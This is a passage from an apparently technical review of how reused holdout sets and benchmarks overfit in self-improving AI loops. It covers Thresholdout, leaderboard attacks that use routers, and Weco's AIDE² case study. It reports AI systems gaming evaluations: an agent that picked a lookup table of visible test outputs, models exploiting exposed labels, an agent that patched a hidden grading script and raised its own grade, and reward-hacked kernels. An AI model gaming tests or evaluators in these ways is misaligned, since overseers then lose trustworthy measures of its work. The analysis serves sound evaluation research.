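The threshold also gets some noise. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a theory first developed to protect individuals in databases. If the answers barely depend on any single held-out example, nothing the analyst builds from them can overfit those examples by much. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits stays below roughly the square of that size.

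With Thresholdout in place, the analyst who had reached 63 percent on coin flips no longer overfitted the holdout set. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 measurements carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 points and noise of 1 point, which is less than their proof requires.

In a self-improvement loop, the search set would serve as the training data and the selection set as the holdout. Whenever the two scores agreed to within a threshold, the evaluator would repeat the search score. Small task sets are again the problem. On 10,000 examples a score's standard error is half a point, so a 4-point difference is unlikely to be noise. On two sets of 100 tasks each, the scores typically differ by 7 points even when true performance is equal, and a threshold wide enough to ignore such differences would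 also miss most overfitting.

### What happened to reused test sets

Thousands of researchers have tuned against the standard machine learning benchmarks for years, so if the worst case were typical, those benchmarks would have become useless long ago. Two groups of studies tested whether this happened.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. A large drop from the public ranking to the final one would have been a sign of it.

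The other studies rebuilt the test sets of image benchmarks by following the original recipe as closely as possible. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) did this for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated this and extended it to ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. Every model lost accuracy on the new pictures, but the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If tuning to the old test set had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most chance to benefit from that tuning. The researchers attribute the drop to slightly harder pictures. The 2018 study also found that the best models' lead grew on fresh data.

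Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations. Models in practice are similar and make many of the same mistakes, so a long series of submissions explores far fewer branches of the tree than the number of submissions would allow. Researchers also usually pay attention to a result only when it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt had already pointed out that people who use a test set this way are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves.

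*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, singles out some exceptions with wide average gaps between public and private scores. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, one team led the public leaderboard and finished eighth on the final one. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). This semi-automatic tuning is about as close as human entrants come to a self-improvement loop.

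### Whether the reassurance extends to agents

The case for optimism rests on how language models search. Bertran and colleagues gave Claude-based research agents eight machine learning problems, from census data to image generation, and let them train models for up to several hundred iterations with the exact validation score as feedback. Validation and holdout performance stayed close together. In a second condition, each agent learned only whether its latest model had beaten the best so far, a one-bit Ladder. On all eight problems, these agents did as well as the others or slightly better on the holdout data. The agents apparently made little use of the digits in the score, because they were choosing among approaches that differed enough for a yes or no to tell them apart.

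In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested far more submissions. For 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, and the system scored them all on the same 2,000 examples. When the system kept the best-scoring change in each round, 19 percent of the accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples. The harm was small, since the final program's true gain was 7.04 points and the reused set overstated it by only 0.43.

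Testing up to 1,600 versions on 2,000 examples gives a ratio of up to 0.8. At 0.8, the boosting attack would raise the score of random guessing to 76 percent. Nothing like that happened, presumably because the model could only adjust a standard pipeline, two components at a time. Such changes leave little room for memorising examples, while an agent that can rewrite all of its own code has much more.

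Human contests are less reassuring on this point than they seem. In the photo contest, the average team submitted about nine times against 3,600 examples, which would gain an attacker less than 2 points. A self-improvement loop that scores 80 versions on 100 yes-or-no tasks, about the size of Zhang and colleagues' paper-acceptance experiment, is back at a ratio of 0.8 scores to tasks if it reports every mean. The ratio is higher for some shared test sets. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition on abstract reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and that they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Those scores went to many different teams, though, and no single entrant received them all as a private series.

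Bertran and colleagues' reassuring result also comes from large validation sets, with at least 5,000 examples each. For a one-bit Ladder that allows 50 submissions and stops after seven improvements, they calculate a margin of 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 100 tasks, the same formula gives margins of 17 and 33 points. In Hu and Tang's loops, which reused as few as 16 questions, winners' scores exceeded their real accuracy, although part of that excess was ordinary luck in selecting the top scorer.

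Bertran and colleagues got their agents to overfit by giving them the validation examples, telling them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs, and, for several problems, shrinking the validation set or corrupting some labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. This fits the view that hiding the examples prevents most overfitting and that scores alone reveal information slowly. But the instructions, the access and often the data all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, or what an agent with the same instructions would do if it saw only the scores.

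A designer who does not want to rely on the agent's habits can get a guarantee by using a stricter test. Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, returns only the decision in each round, never a score, and tests each candidate against the current version on the tasks where the two differ. It divides a fixed chance of error among all the decision histories that could have occurred. The test has to be strict because there are about 660 million possible histories after 199 rounds with eight candidates each and three acceptances. In the forest-cover experiment, REUSE accepted 3.2 changes per run instead of 13, none of them false, and still reached an improvement of 7.02 points.

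A candidate must improve by much more to be accepted when the test set is the size that self-modifying agents usually get. With 100 pass/fail tasks, one candidate per round and a 5 percent chance of error, split evenly between the test and the estimate of the gain, REUSE accepts a first-round candidate that passes eight tasks the current version fails, provided it fails none that the current version passes. If it fails one of those, it must pass ten instead of eight. By round 80, after three acceptances, a candidate must pass 39 tasks that the current version fails, even if it fails none that the current version passes.

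## Benchmarks that report several scores: why detail leaks faster

The methods described so far compare versions by one score, so at any moment there is one best version to beat. Many evaluations of agents report several scores, such as accuracy in each domain, cost and speed. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyzes how these extra scores affect a hidden test set. Blum and Hardt explain that reused benchmarks have stayed reliable because people in effect apply the Ladder's rule themselves. That explanation is weaker when a version can be best in many ways.

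### One hidden test set, many rankings

Suppose a benchmark has d criteria, such as the error rates on d kinds of task, where lower is better. A submission's profile is its d true error rates. A weighting is a list of d nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It gives each submission a single score, the weighted average of its profile, so the ranking and the winner can depend on the weighting.

In Allouah and Duchi's weighted leaderboard, a developer submits a model in each round and a user requests a weighting. Both may base their choices on every earlier reply. The evaluator replies with an estimate of the best value that any submission so far has reached under that weighting, and does not report the new submission's score separately. The leaderboard is valid if, with high probability, the replies in all k rounds are close to the true best values. If users can request only one weighting,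 this is the problem the Ladder solves.

Their example has two criteria, called A and B here, and three submissions:

| Submission | Error on A | Error on B | Equal weights | All weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under equal weights, the second submission beats the first by 0.1. The third is no better than the first under equal weights, but it beats both others by at least 0.3 for a user who cares only about B. Each submission was therefore the best under some weighting when it arrived. A leaderboard using only equal weights would have changed at the second submission but not the third.

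Frontier capacity is the greatest number of profiles that can arrive one after another, each beating all the earlier ones by at least a margin γ under some permitted weighting. With a single criterion, the error rate has to fall by γ each time, so a margin of 5 percentage points gives a capacity of 21. With five criteria and the same margin, the capacity is 101 if users may ask about only one criterion at a time. If users may mix the criteria freely, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For a simulation with 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi constructed a sequence of 4,096 such profiles.

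### How large the hidden set must be

Let n* be the smallest number of hidden examples that keeps the weighted leaderboard valid for k submissions, with the permitted error and the chance of failure both fixed. Allouah and Duchi prove that

- n* = Θ(log k) for any fixed number of criteria d;
- n* = Θ(√k) once d ≥ C log k.

Θ means "grows in proportion to, up to constant factors", and C is a constant. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. Between the two cases, the required size grows exponentially with d until it reaches the √k level.

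The √k level also applies when every submission gets an accurate score and the designer adapts to the reports. This is the n² limit that Blum and Hardt avoided by tracking only the best submission. Once there are about log k criteria, tracking only the best gives almost no advantage. The theorem covers the worst case, though, and leaves C unspecified, so it doesn't settle whether five or ten criteria are already too many.

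The proof shows how a leaderboard of best values can reveal ordinary scores. Suppose a designer wants to know how well some random guesses match the hidden answers. It puts one guess in each of the three submissions in the table, so that a good match lowers that submission's errors on both criteria by up to 0.02 and a poor match raises them by up to 0.02. Under equal weights, the second submission scores between 0.38 and 0.42, and the first scores at least 0.48. The reported best value must therefore belong to the second submission, and its difference from 0.40 shows how well that guess matches. With all the weight on B, the best value similarly reveals how well the third submission's guess matches.

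If the leaderboard used only equal weights, the third guess would stay hidden, because that submission could not get below 0.48. Each further profile in a long sequence reveals one more guess, and the designer can then combine the lucky ones by majority vote, as in the boosting attack. Allouah and Duchi simulated this on 2,000 coin-flip labels with 36 criteria. With the most submissions, the leaderboard's error was more than four times as large as with a single weighting.

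In the worst case, naming the winner without giving any numbers still leaks detail. The designer can submit each guess alongside a dummy whose true error it knows, and the winner shows whether the guess's error is higher or lower than the dummy's. Repeating the comparison with new dummies narrows down the guess's error by binary search, which takes a few extra submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also extend the Ladder to several criteria. An evaluator can't simply discard a submission that fails to improve under the weighting requested at the time. If the current leader has errors of 0 on A and 1 on B, and a newcomer has the reverse, the newcomer is useless to a user who cares about A and perfect for one who cares about B. Their Frontier Ladder therefore checks every permitted weighting:

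1. The evaluator keeps a set of retained profiles, starting with one that is wrong about everything.
2. It scores each new submission on the hidden examples and finds the weighting under which the submission improves most on the retained set.
3. It compares that improvement with a threshold, using some random noise in the comparison.
4. If the improvement passes, the evaluator adds noise to the whole profile and retains the noisy copy. Otherwise the set stays as it was.
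5. It reports the best retained value under the weighting that the user requested.

Frontier capacity limits how often step 4 can release anything. When the capacity is small, the Frontier Ladder needs a number of examples that grows with log k. When the capacity is large, it is better to ignore the geometry and add noise to the best measured value, which takes about √k examples. The two methods together give the upper bounds in the theorem.

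The Frontier Ladder is currently a theoretical tool. With one criterion, 80 submissions, a target error of 5 points and a 5 percent chance of failure, the published formula requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 156,000/n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is more than 15 times the full range of possible scores. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler mechanisms could work at realistic sizes.

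### An attack on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi attacked archived copies of four language model benchmarks to see whether the weakness appears on real data. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite are standardised test suites, LiveBench regularly refreshes its questions to limit contamination, and the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models with downloadable weights.

The attack requires no training. It takes two strong models that make different mistakes, such as Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 on HELM Capabilities, and builds thousands of routers. Each router uses a random rule to choose which model answers each question. The benchmarks publish each model's result on each question, so the researchers could score the routers without running any model.

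They compared two kinds of feedback, both already restricted to submissions that are in some sense the best:

- **Detailed feedback.** The evaluator publishes a router's score on every criterion, unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all of them and better on one. The submissions that survive such a test form a Pareto front.
- **A single score.** The evaluator publishes a router's overall score only when it sets a new record.

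The attacker then builds a final router that sends each question to the model chosen by most of the promising rules. With detailed feedback, the promising rules are the published ones whose overall result beats the midpoint between the two models' results. With a single score, they are the rules that set a record.

In each of 250 trials, the researchers randomly divided the questions into a set that supplied the feedback and a held-out set twice as large. They measured the largest gap at any point between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions, and took the 90th percentile across trials. They also counted false winners, meaning final routers that ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. Each pair of figures in the table gives detailed feedback first and a single score second.

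| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | Score gap (points) | False winners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.36 / 3.86 | 93.2 / 56.0 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 10.54 / 7.22 | 88.4 / 76.0 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.62 / 2.00 | 99.2 / 0.8 |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.93 / 3.48 | 100 / 61.2 |
| Average | | | | 8.36 / 4.14 | 95.2 / 48.5 |

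No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every first place was false. With detailed feedback, the attack also needed the evaluator to have published the profiles of both underlying models. That happened in 93.2, 88.4, 99.2 and 100 percent of trials. These figures exactly match the false-winner rates in the table, so the attack seems to have worked whenever it could run.

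On HELM Capabilities, the evaluator published about 1,018 of the random routers' profiles per trial when it gave detailed feedback, but about two records when it gave a single score.

The single score leaked too. On LiveBench, which had the fewest questions, about two records per trial were enough to produce a false winner three times out of four. With so few rules to combine, the final router was probably little more than the luckiest of some two thousand attempts. The gaps are also partly due to chance. On HELM Lite, random routers almost never set a record, so the attacker had nothing to combine, yet the gap was still 2 points.

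When the evaluator on HELM Capabilities published only improvements of more than half a point, false winners fell to 66.8 percent with detailed feedback and 8.4 percent with a single score. Larger margins reduced false winners further, but the evaluator eventually withheld real improvements too, and the published scores became less accurate.

These are deliberate attacks that use many submissions, between 10 and 31 per reused question. The loop discussed above, with 80 versions and 100 tasks, makes 0.8 per task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects ordinary model development. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains held on fresh data. Ordinary models might also differ too little to become best in many different ways, in which case the worst case would rarely arise.

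### Domain scores, costs and Pareto fronts

A self-improvement loop can easily report several scores without anyone deciding to weaken the safeguard. Suppose 100 pass/fail selection tasks come from five domains with 20 tasks each. The five domain means can take 21⁵ combinations of values, or about 22 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for the overall mean. For ten rounds of domain means on 10,000 tasks, the same history count as before gives an upper bound of 13.9 points on the gap between the overall score and the true pass rate, compared with 6.9 points for ten rounds of overall means.

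Reports of cost and speed add further criteria. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent rewrite itself over 15 rounds and chose the agent for each next rewrite by a fixed formula:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and a version that runs out of time loses half of its utility. Saving $2 per problem raises utility as much as gaining 10 points of accuracy.

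The results from Robeyns and colleagues also show that a short run can produce different best versions on different measures. Five of the 16 versions ranked first on at least one of six measures: accuracy on four benchmarks, average cost and average time. The sixth rewrite was the best at editing files, the eleventh at finding symbols in code, the twelfth was the cheapest and fastest, the fourteenth led on SWE-bench and the fifteenth on competitive programming. The agent could see all of these figures because it worked from an archive of its own results. If the tasks had been a hidden selection set, each measure would have given the agent another ranking to optimize against.

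The formula avoids the problem because it fixes one weighting before the loop starts. In Allouah and Duchi's framework, a weighted leaderboard that permits only one weighting is an ordinary leaderboard, however many criteria it combines. An evaluator that computed U privately and returned only U would leak as much as a single score. However, nobody could later use the run to pick a slower, more accurate version.

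Some newer systems keep that choice open. The system in *ParetoSaddler* (2026) keeps an archive of harnesses on the Pareto front of quality and cost, uses it to guide further changes, and applies the deployer's preference between the two only at the end. *HarnessPro* (2026) describes a loop that drops candidates whose validation pass rate is lower than the starting harness's, and also drops any that another candidate dominates on pass rate and cost. The researchers keep a final test set out of both steps.

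With only two criteria, these systems are in theory much closer to the single-score case than to the √k case. Noise may matter more. When *ParetoSaddler* ran the same harness six times on each of 20 tasks, the standard deviation between runs averaged 18.8 percent of the mean for quality and 25.6 percent for cost. A version can therefore join a Pareto front because one run happened to be cheap, so *ParetoSaddler* repeats every evaluation to make this less likely.

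Reporting the identifiers of tasks that an edit fixed or broke reveals even more, because each task becomes a separate criterion. Wang and colleagues also tell their meta-agent whether each fix or break recurred on a rerun and how often the harness code raised errors. They acknowledge that this feedback can make validation accuracy overstate test accuracy, and they bound the difference by how much the feedback reveals about the validation tasks.

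### Written verdicts from a judge with hidden instructions

An evaluator can also give feedback in words, and counting the possible scores doesn't help much in estimating how much a paragraph reveals. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a loop with written feedback for 30 invented research tasks in quantitative finance, robotics and pharmacy. Each task requires a whole code repository with a report, plots and result files, so there is no single correct answer to check against.

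The harness here is a long prompt that describes a team of agents, what each must hand over, and the order in which they work. In each round, the agent solves the task with the current harness. A language model judge compares the new repository with the previous round's and picks a winner or declares a tie. The meta-agent then rewrites the harness using the history of these comparisons.

The meta-agent never sees the judge's instructions, which list six criteria: coverage of the required files, empirical rigour, reproducibility, presentation, engineering quality and fit to the task. A verdict of win, loss or tie would carry at most 1.6 bits of information on its own.

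However, the meta-agent's prompt also contains the judge's written reasons verbatim, a list of lessons for the next version, and a checklist that counts recurring defects. In Lee, Xu and colleagues' printed example, the judge declared a tie between two identical submissions, so the verdict gave no direction. The reasons still ran to more than 200 words. The judge first went through the required files, then objected that the report called a result statistically significant although the results file gave p = 0.122, that an analysis of the periods before and after 2020 was missing, and that one file contained invalid JSON. Anyone who read a few such explanations could reconstruct much of the hidden list.

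Lee, Xu and colleagues expect this. They describe the loop as following an implicit preference, and note that the comparisons can indirectly align the harness with the hidden instructions. This benefits them because they want the harness to improve on the task at hand. As a model of hiding an evaluator from a self-modifying agent, their setup shows that withholding the grading prompt achieves little if the grader explains its grades.

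The evolved harnesses are consistent with such alignment. For the task of predicting the angles of protein side chains, the starting harness named ten general roles, including a specialist in molecular dynamics and another in portfolio planning. A later version had an agent whose only job was to compare the report's numbers with the results files, another to check the training logs against the reported metrics, and a third to make sure that the main program no longer printed a placeholder greeting. The judge's hidden list includes reproducibility and consistency between report and metrics. But the meta-agent could also read the submitted files, so it may have found some of these defects that way.

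Most of the judge's feedback described real faults in the agent's work. Fixing a report that contradicts its own data is an improvement by any standard, so this feedback differs from a leaked answer key, but it makes the result harder to measure. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the evolved harness won 20 of 30 comparisons against the same model at its maximum reasoning effort. The comparisons used the same tasks and six criteria that had produced the feedback, and the baseline had received none of it. The win count therefore reflects both better repositories and repositories better fitted to this judge. Comparing the finished repositories under criteria not used in the loop, or having experts in the three fields assess them, would help separate the two.

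## AIDE²: a research agent whose rewrites are kept by one private grade

The judge in Lee, Xu and colleagues' loop explained its decisions at length, and the explanations revealed its hidden criteria. AIDE², which Weco AI published in September 2026, instead uses a single score to decide whether to keep a rewritten agent, and the score comes from data that the agent cannot see while it works. The gains from an eight-day run carried over to outside tests, but the winning agent also contained a patch to one of the hidden scoring scripts.

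AIDE, the company's original research agent, writes a candidate program for a machine learning or programming task, runs it to get a score, and then tries to improve on its best candidates. The resulting programs form a tree. AIDE² adds a second loop, in which an outer-loop agent rewrites the code of an inner agent that solves tasks in this way.

### A public score and a private grade

Every task in AIDE²'s suite, which covers AI research and development, has a public score and a private grade. The inner agent sees the public score of each candidate and uses those scores to decide what to try next and what to submit. An evaluator then grades the submitted program on private data. If sᵢ(a) is the program that agent a submits on task i, Gᵢ is that task's private grade and there are m tasks, the agent's overall grade is the mean

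g(a) = (G₁(s₁(a)) + G₂(s₂(a)) + … + Gₘ(sₘ(a))) / m

At step k, the outer loop rewrites the incumbent a*, the best-graded agent so far, to produce aₖ. If g(aₖ) > g(a*), aₖ becomes the incumbent. Otherwise a* stays, and the next rewrite starts from it again.

Every version gets the same fixed budget, so a rewrite cannot win by spending more on each task, though it can win by wasting less. An agent with shorter prompts, for example, gets more attempts for the same money. The fixed budget also counts against some popular ideas, such as having the agent settle its submission by majority vote. The outer loop tried several such schemes, and the best graded 0.031 below the incumbent. In its analyses, the outer loop repeatedly noted that the extra model calls used budget that could have gone to more search.

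The outer loop can edit the inner agent's harness, which includes its prompts, its search policy, what it remembers and how it chooses a submission. The language model, which was Google's Gemini 3 Flash in this run, stays fixed. The tasks, budget and grading also stay fixed by design. The outer-loop agent, or meta-agent, was Weco's production research agent, which Weco's engineers had built by hand. It did not change during the run, so AIDE² rewrote only its task agent.

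Weco had good reason to distrust the public score. Its own benchmark, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite that checks features one at a time and a hidden suite that combines them. In one run, AIDE, using OpenAI's Codex, had to write a C compiler. One candidate was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. AIDE instead selected a candidate that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs from a 2,900-line table. That candidate passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 exploited label information in a simple classification task whose public evaluation labels were in the workspace.

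Under AIDE²'s rule, an agent that submitted the lookup table would get no credit for that task, and a version that did this regularly would lose to one that didn't. The private grade therefore tests how well an agent both writes and judges its own candidates.

Unlike the three-set scheme, which hides whole tasks, AIDE² hides part of each task, so the outer loop can study the same tasks that produce the private grades. A harness rule that happens to suit this suite, such as always trying one type of model first, would work like a benchmark-wide shortcut, and only testing on tasks from outside the suite could reveal it.

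### Ninety-nine rewrites

The main run lasted eight days without human help. The outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and seven replaced the incumbent. The grade rose from 0.703 for the starting agent to 0.778 for the final one, which came from step 85. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same suite. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites.

These grades are noisy. An agent takes a different path through a task each time it runs, and the score of any one program can also vary. Weco regards differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, and several rejected rewrites missed by about that much. One that tuned how often the agent explores received a grade of 0.748, 0.006 short, and might have been accepted if it had been graded again. The accepted rewrites benefited from the same kind of luck. Together they added 0.075, an average of about 0.011 each,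 which is not far above the differences Weco dismisses.

If all 99 rewrites were exactly as good as the starting agent and only noise separated their grades, the loop would still accept about four of them. The first rewrite would have a one in two chance of beating the starting agent, the second a one in three chance of beating both earlier versions, and so on down to one in a hundred for the last. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 4.2. The actual counts of two, four and seven are not far from that. But many rewrites were clearly worse than the incumbent, some by as much as 0.09, and had little chance of a lucky win, so 4.2 overstates how many would be accepted through noise alone.

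The size of the rise is slightly better evidence. By the earlier estimate for the best of 100 equally good versions, luck alone would produce a rise of 0.075 only if the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. That would be a lot of noise, but the grades alone can't rule it out.

The acceptance rule does not correct for luck. The Ladder reports a new score only when it clearly beats the record, whereas AIDE² returned every grade and accepted any gain, however small. The rejected rewrites' grades repeatedly imply the same incumbent grade, 0.754, so the loop seems to have stored each incumbent's original grade, luck included, without measuring it again. Weco acknowledges that one falsely accepted rewrite can derail the rest of the search. Grading each apparent winner a second time before promoting it would have been a precaution requiring little extra work, since only seven appeared in eight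 days.

Returning every grade also reveals more about the private data than returning only the decisions would. Weco prints some grades to four decimal places. At that precision, 99 grades could carry up to about 1,300 bits, while a list of which seven rewrites won carries about 34. The real leak must be much smaller than 1,300 bits, because much of the variation in grades comes from chance differences between the agent's runs.

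Weco also tested whether a rewritten agent should take over the rewriting, which it calls the ignition test. Six more runs of 50 steps started from the agent accepted at step 47. That agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-built agent did it in the other three. The average final grade was 0.780 for the self-driven runs and 0.782 for the others. The self-driven runs got near their final grade after about 20 steps and the others after about 40, but Weco considers three runs on each side too few to draw a conclusion. Both averages are close to the main run's 0.778, but this is only weak support for that figure because the same selection bias affects every run.

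### What the final agent's code gives away

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring candidate, so nearly all its programs descended from one first draft. The final agent drafts programs under five strategies, ranging from conservative to aggressive rewriting. It usually chooses among them with a standard rule that favours strategies with good results so far, with a bonus for those it has tried less. In 30 percent of steps it instead picks a strategy at random, with better odds for those that have produced high scores. Every five steps it takes the best program found so far and improves it under a different strategy.

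The final agent also keeps its prompts short. The starting agent pasted every earlier candidate and its output into each prompt, and on some tasks the prompts grew longer than the model could read and the run failed. The final agent instead includes a summary of the first and the most recent candidates. When at least 15 percent of candidates have crashed, it adds up to three recurring error messages.

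These changes show what the outer loop could read besides g(a). Before the next rewrite, a reviewer in the outer loop explores the artifacts from earlier evaluations. It could see the public scores. It would need a step-by-step record of the search to notice that refining one line of programs stalls, and the execution logs to write a rule about recurring error messages. All of this is ordinary search-set material, and Lee and colleagues' classification experiments suggest the loop would have learned much less without it.

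Another change in the final agent's code depended on a flaw in one task's held-out scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a submitted program failed any one of them. The change is a small patch that stops a single failure from crashing the whole evaluation. The outer-loop agent described it as a low-risk fix for a "verified failure mode".

A mean over the whole suite can't reveal that, because a script crashing on one task lowers g(a) a little, just as a weak solution would. The outer-loop agent must have seen the script, a record of it failing, or the same code failing somewhere the agent could watch. In each case, some information about how the private grading worked had reached the stage that writes new code.

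The patch also worked, which means that code under selection could change how the evaluator arrived at its grade. Node 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine had the same power when it removed the markers its checker searched for. Weco points out that the system repaired a broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. That seems fair, since a script that discards 19 good results because of one bad one doesn't measure what its designer wanted. But the repair also raised the system's own grade. Suppose the suite had ten tasks, and the patch lifted one of them from 0 to 0.5. That alone would add 0.05 to g(a), two thirds of the whole rise from 0.703, without any better research. The human-built agent's 0.749 came from a script that could still crash, so the two grades are not quite comparable.

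When a grader is broken, people normally fix it for every version and grade the incumbent again. The outer loop couldn't do that, because it could only put the fix into the version it was writing. A human reading the seven accepted changes could have made the correction in minutes if they recognised the patch among the changes to search policy and memory. Weco itself finds the discovered agents hard to interpret and can't say which parts matter.

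One rule in the final agent does nothing. It is meant to avoid submitting a lucky one-off, and it penalises each candidate by its distance from the median of the top few. The penalty never reverses the order of two candidates, and when Weco replayed the rule over its outside test runs, it had never changed a choice. Because the private grade judges whole agents, a component that does nothing can be kept along with one that helps.

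The last leak is a reminder to the model, now included in every prompt in which the final agent asks for code, that the solution will be scored on a private split the model cannot see and that it should prefer robust approaches that generalise. This is sound advice, and it reveals the layout of the evaluation but none of its contents. However, the agent's good behaviour may depend partly on being told that a hidden check exists, which matters for the results on reward hacking below.

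### Four benchmarks from outside

Weco compared the starting agent, the agent from step 47, the final agent and the human-built agent on benchmarks that the loop had not used. Within each benchmark, all four had the same limits on money or steps.

ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, where there is no perfect answer and better heuristics score higher. MLE-Bench consists of past Kaggle competitions. FML-Bench has 18 machine learning research tasks. In the test built on WeatherBench 2, the agent improves the part of a weather model that computes the motion of the atmosphere, and the score is the gain in forecast skill over the unmodified code. Weco considers this test unlike anything in the selection suite. The figures after ± are standard errors.

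| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (skill gain) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (% improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

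The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and on ALE-Bench the difference is more than seven standard errors, so noise can't explain the whole rise in the grade. The patched script can't either, because these benchmarks have their own scoring.

The gains over the human-built agent are more modest. The final agent was far ahead on ALE-Bench, about one standard error ahead on MLE-Bench and level on FML-Bench. The large gap on the weather task is based on means of only three runs per agent, and the large errors on two of those means show that those agents' results varied widely from run to run. The rewritten agents may just have been more dependable on that task. The table supports Weco's claim that the final agent matches or exceeds the human-built one.

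The comparison between step 47 and the final agent bears more directly on the acceptance rule, because between them the loop accepted at least one more rewrite for raising the private grade. ALE-Bench improved by another 77 points, with a standard error of about 28. The other three benchmarks did not improve, and the MLE-Bench score fell slightly. Most of the general improvement came by the middle of the run, and later gains may have been partly luck or partly specific to the selection tasks. Weco ran the outside benchmarks only on agents from this run, so nobody knows whether the runs with two and four acceptances produced anything as good.

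Some of the gain also came from fixing a plain defect in the starting agent, whose prompts grew too long. When Weco raised the budget to $20 a run to test the agents with stronger models, 48 of the starting agent's ALE-Bench runs stopped early because the prompt had become too long for the model. By the end of a run, the final agent's prompts were about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench and 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench. With the final agent's harness, Gemini 3 Flash reached 1858 on ALE-Bench, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 reached 1796 with the starting agent's harness. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well with either harness. Finding this defect automatically was useful, though an engineer with a profiler would have found it too.

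### Kernels that are fast only on the test

To measure reward hacking, Weco borrowed the design of Zhao and colleagues' *SpecBench*, in which the agent optimises a score it can see and the researchers then check how much of the gain carries over to real use. The tasks came from KernelBench, where an agent replaces part of a neural network with custom code for a graphics processor, called a kernel. The agent saw how much faster its kernel ran in an isolated test. Weco then used the kernel to train a small language model or one of two image classifiers and timed it again.

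A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast in the isolated test but, in training, either crashed or lost more than half of that speedup. Across 38 combinations of kernel and training setting, the reward hacking rate was 55 percent for the starting agent, 39 percent for the agent from step 47, 32 percent for the final agent and 39 percent for the human-built agent.

In whole numbers that is 21, 15, 12 and 15 out of 38. The drop from 21 to 12 is suggestive, at about two standard errors if the combinations are independent. The final agent's advantage over the human-built one is only three kernels, which could easily be due to chance. The definition also counts kernels that were tuned honestly for the shape of the test input but lose their advantage on other shapes.

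Weco says the loop never explicitly optimised for reduced reward hacking. That is true of the kernel tasks, which the loop never saw, but the private grade did penalise a closely related behaviour on every selection task. Agents that submitted programs fitted to the public score got lower private grades, so selection favoured agents that avoided doing so. Less reward hacking is therefore roughly what one would expect. The result is still encouraging, because the reduction carried over to a different kind of task.

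The reminder about a private split may also explain the drop. It goes into every request for code, and reading it may be enough to make a model write more careful kernels. Weco says that the robustness changes may account for the drop but that its data don't identify which rewrites produced it. A quick test would be to add that one sentence to the starting agent's prompts and repeat the kernel tests. If the sentence produced most of the drop, the result would be mainly about prompting, and eight days of selection would not have been needed to find it.

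### The missing comparison

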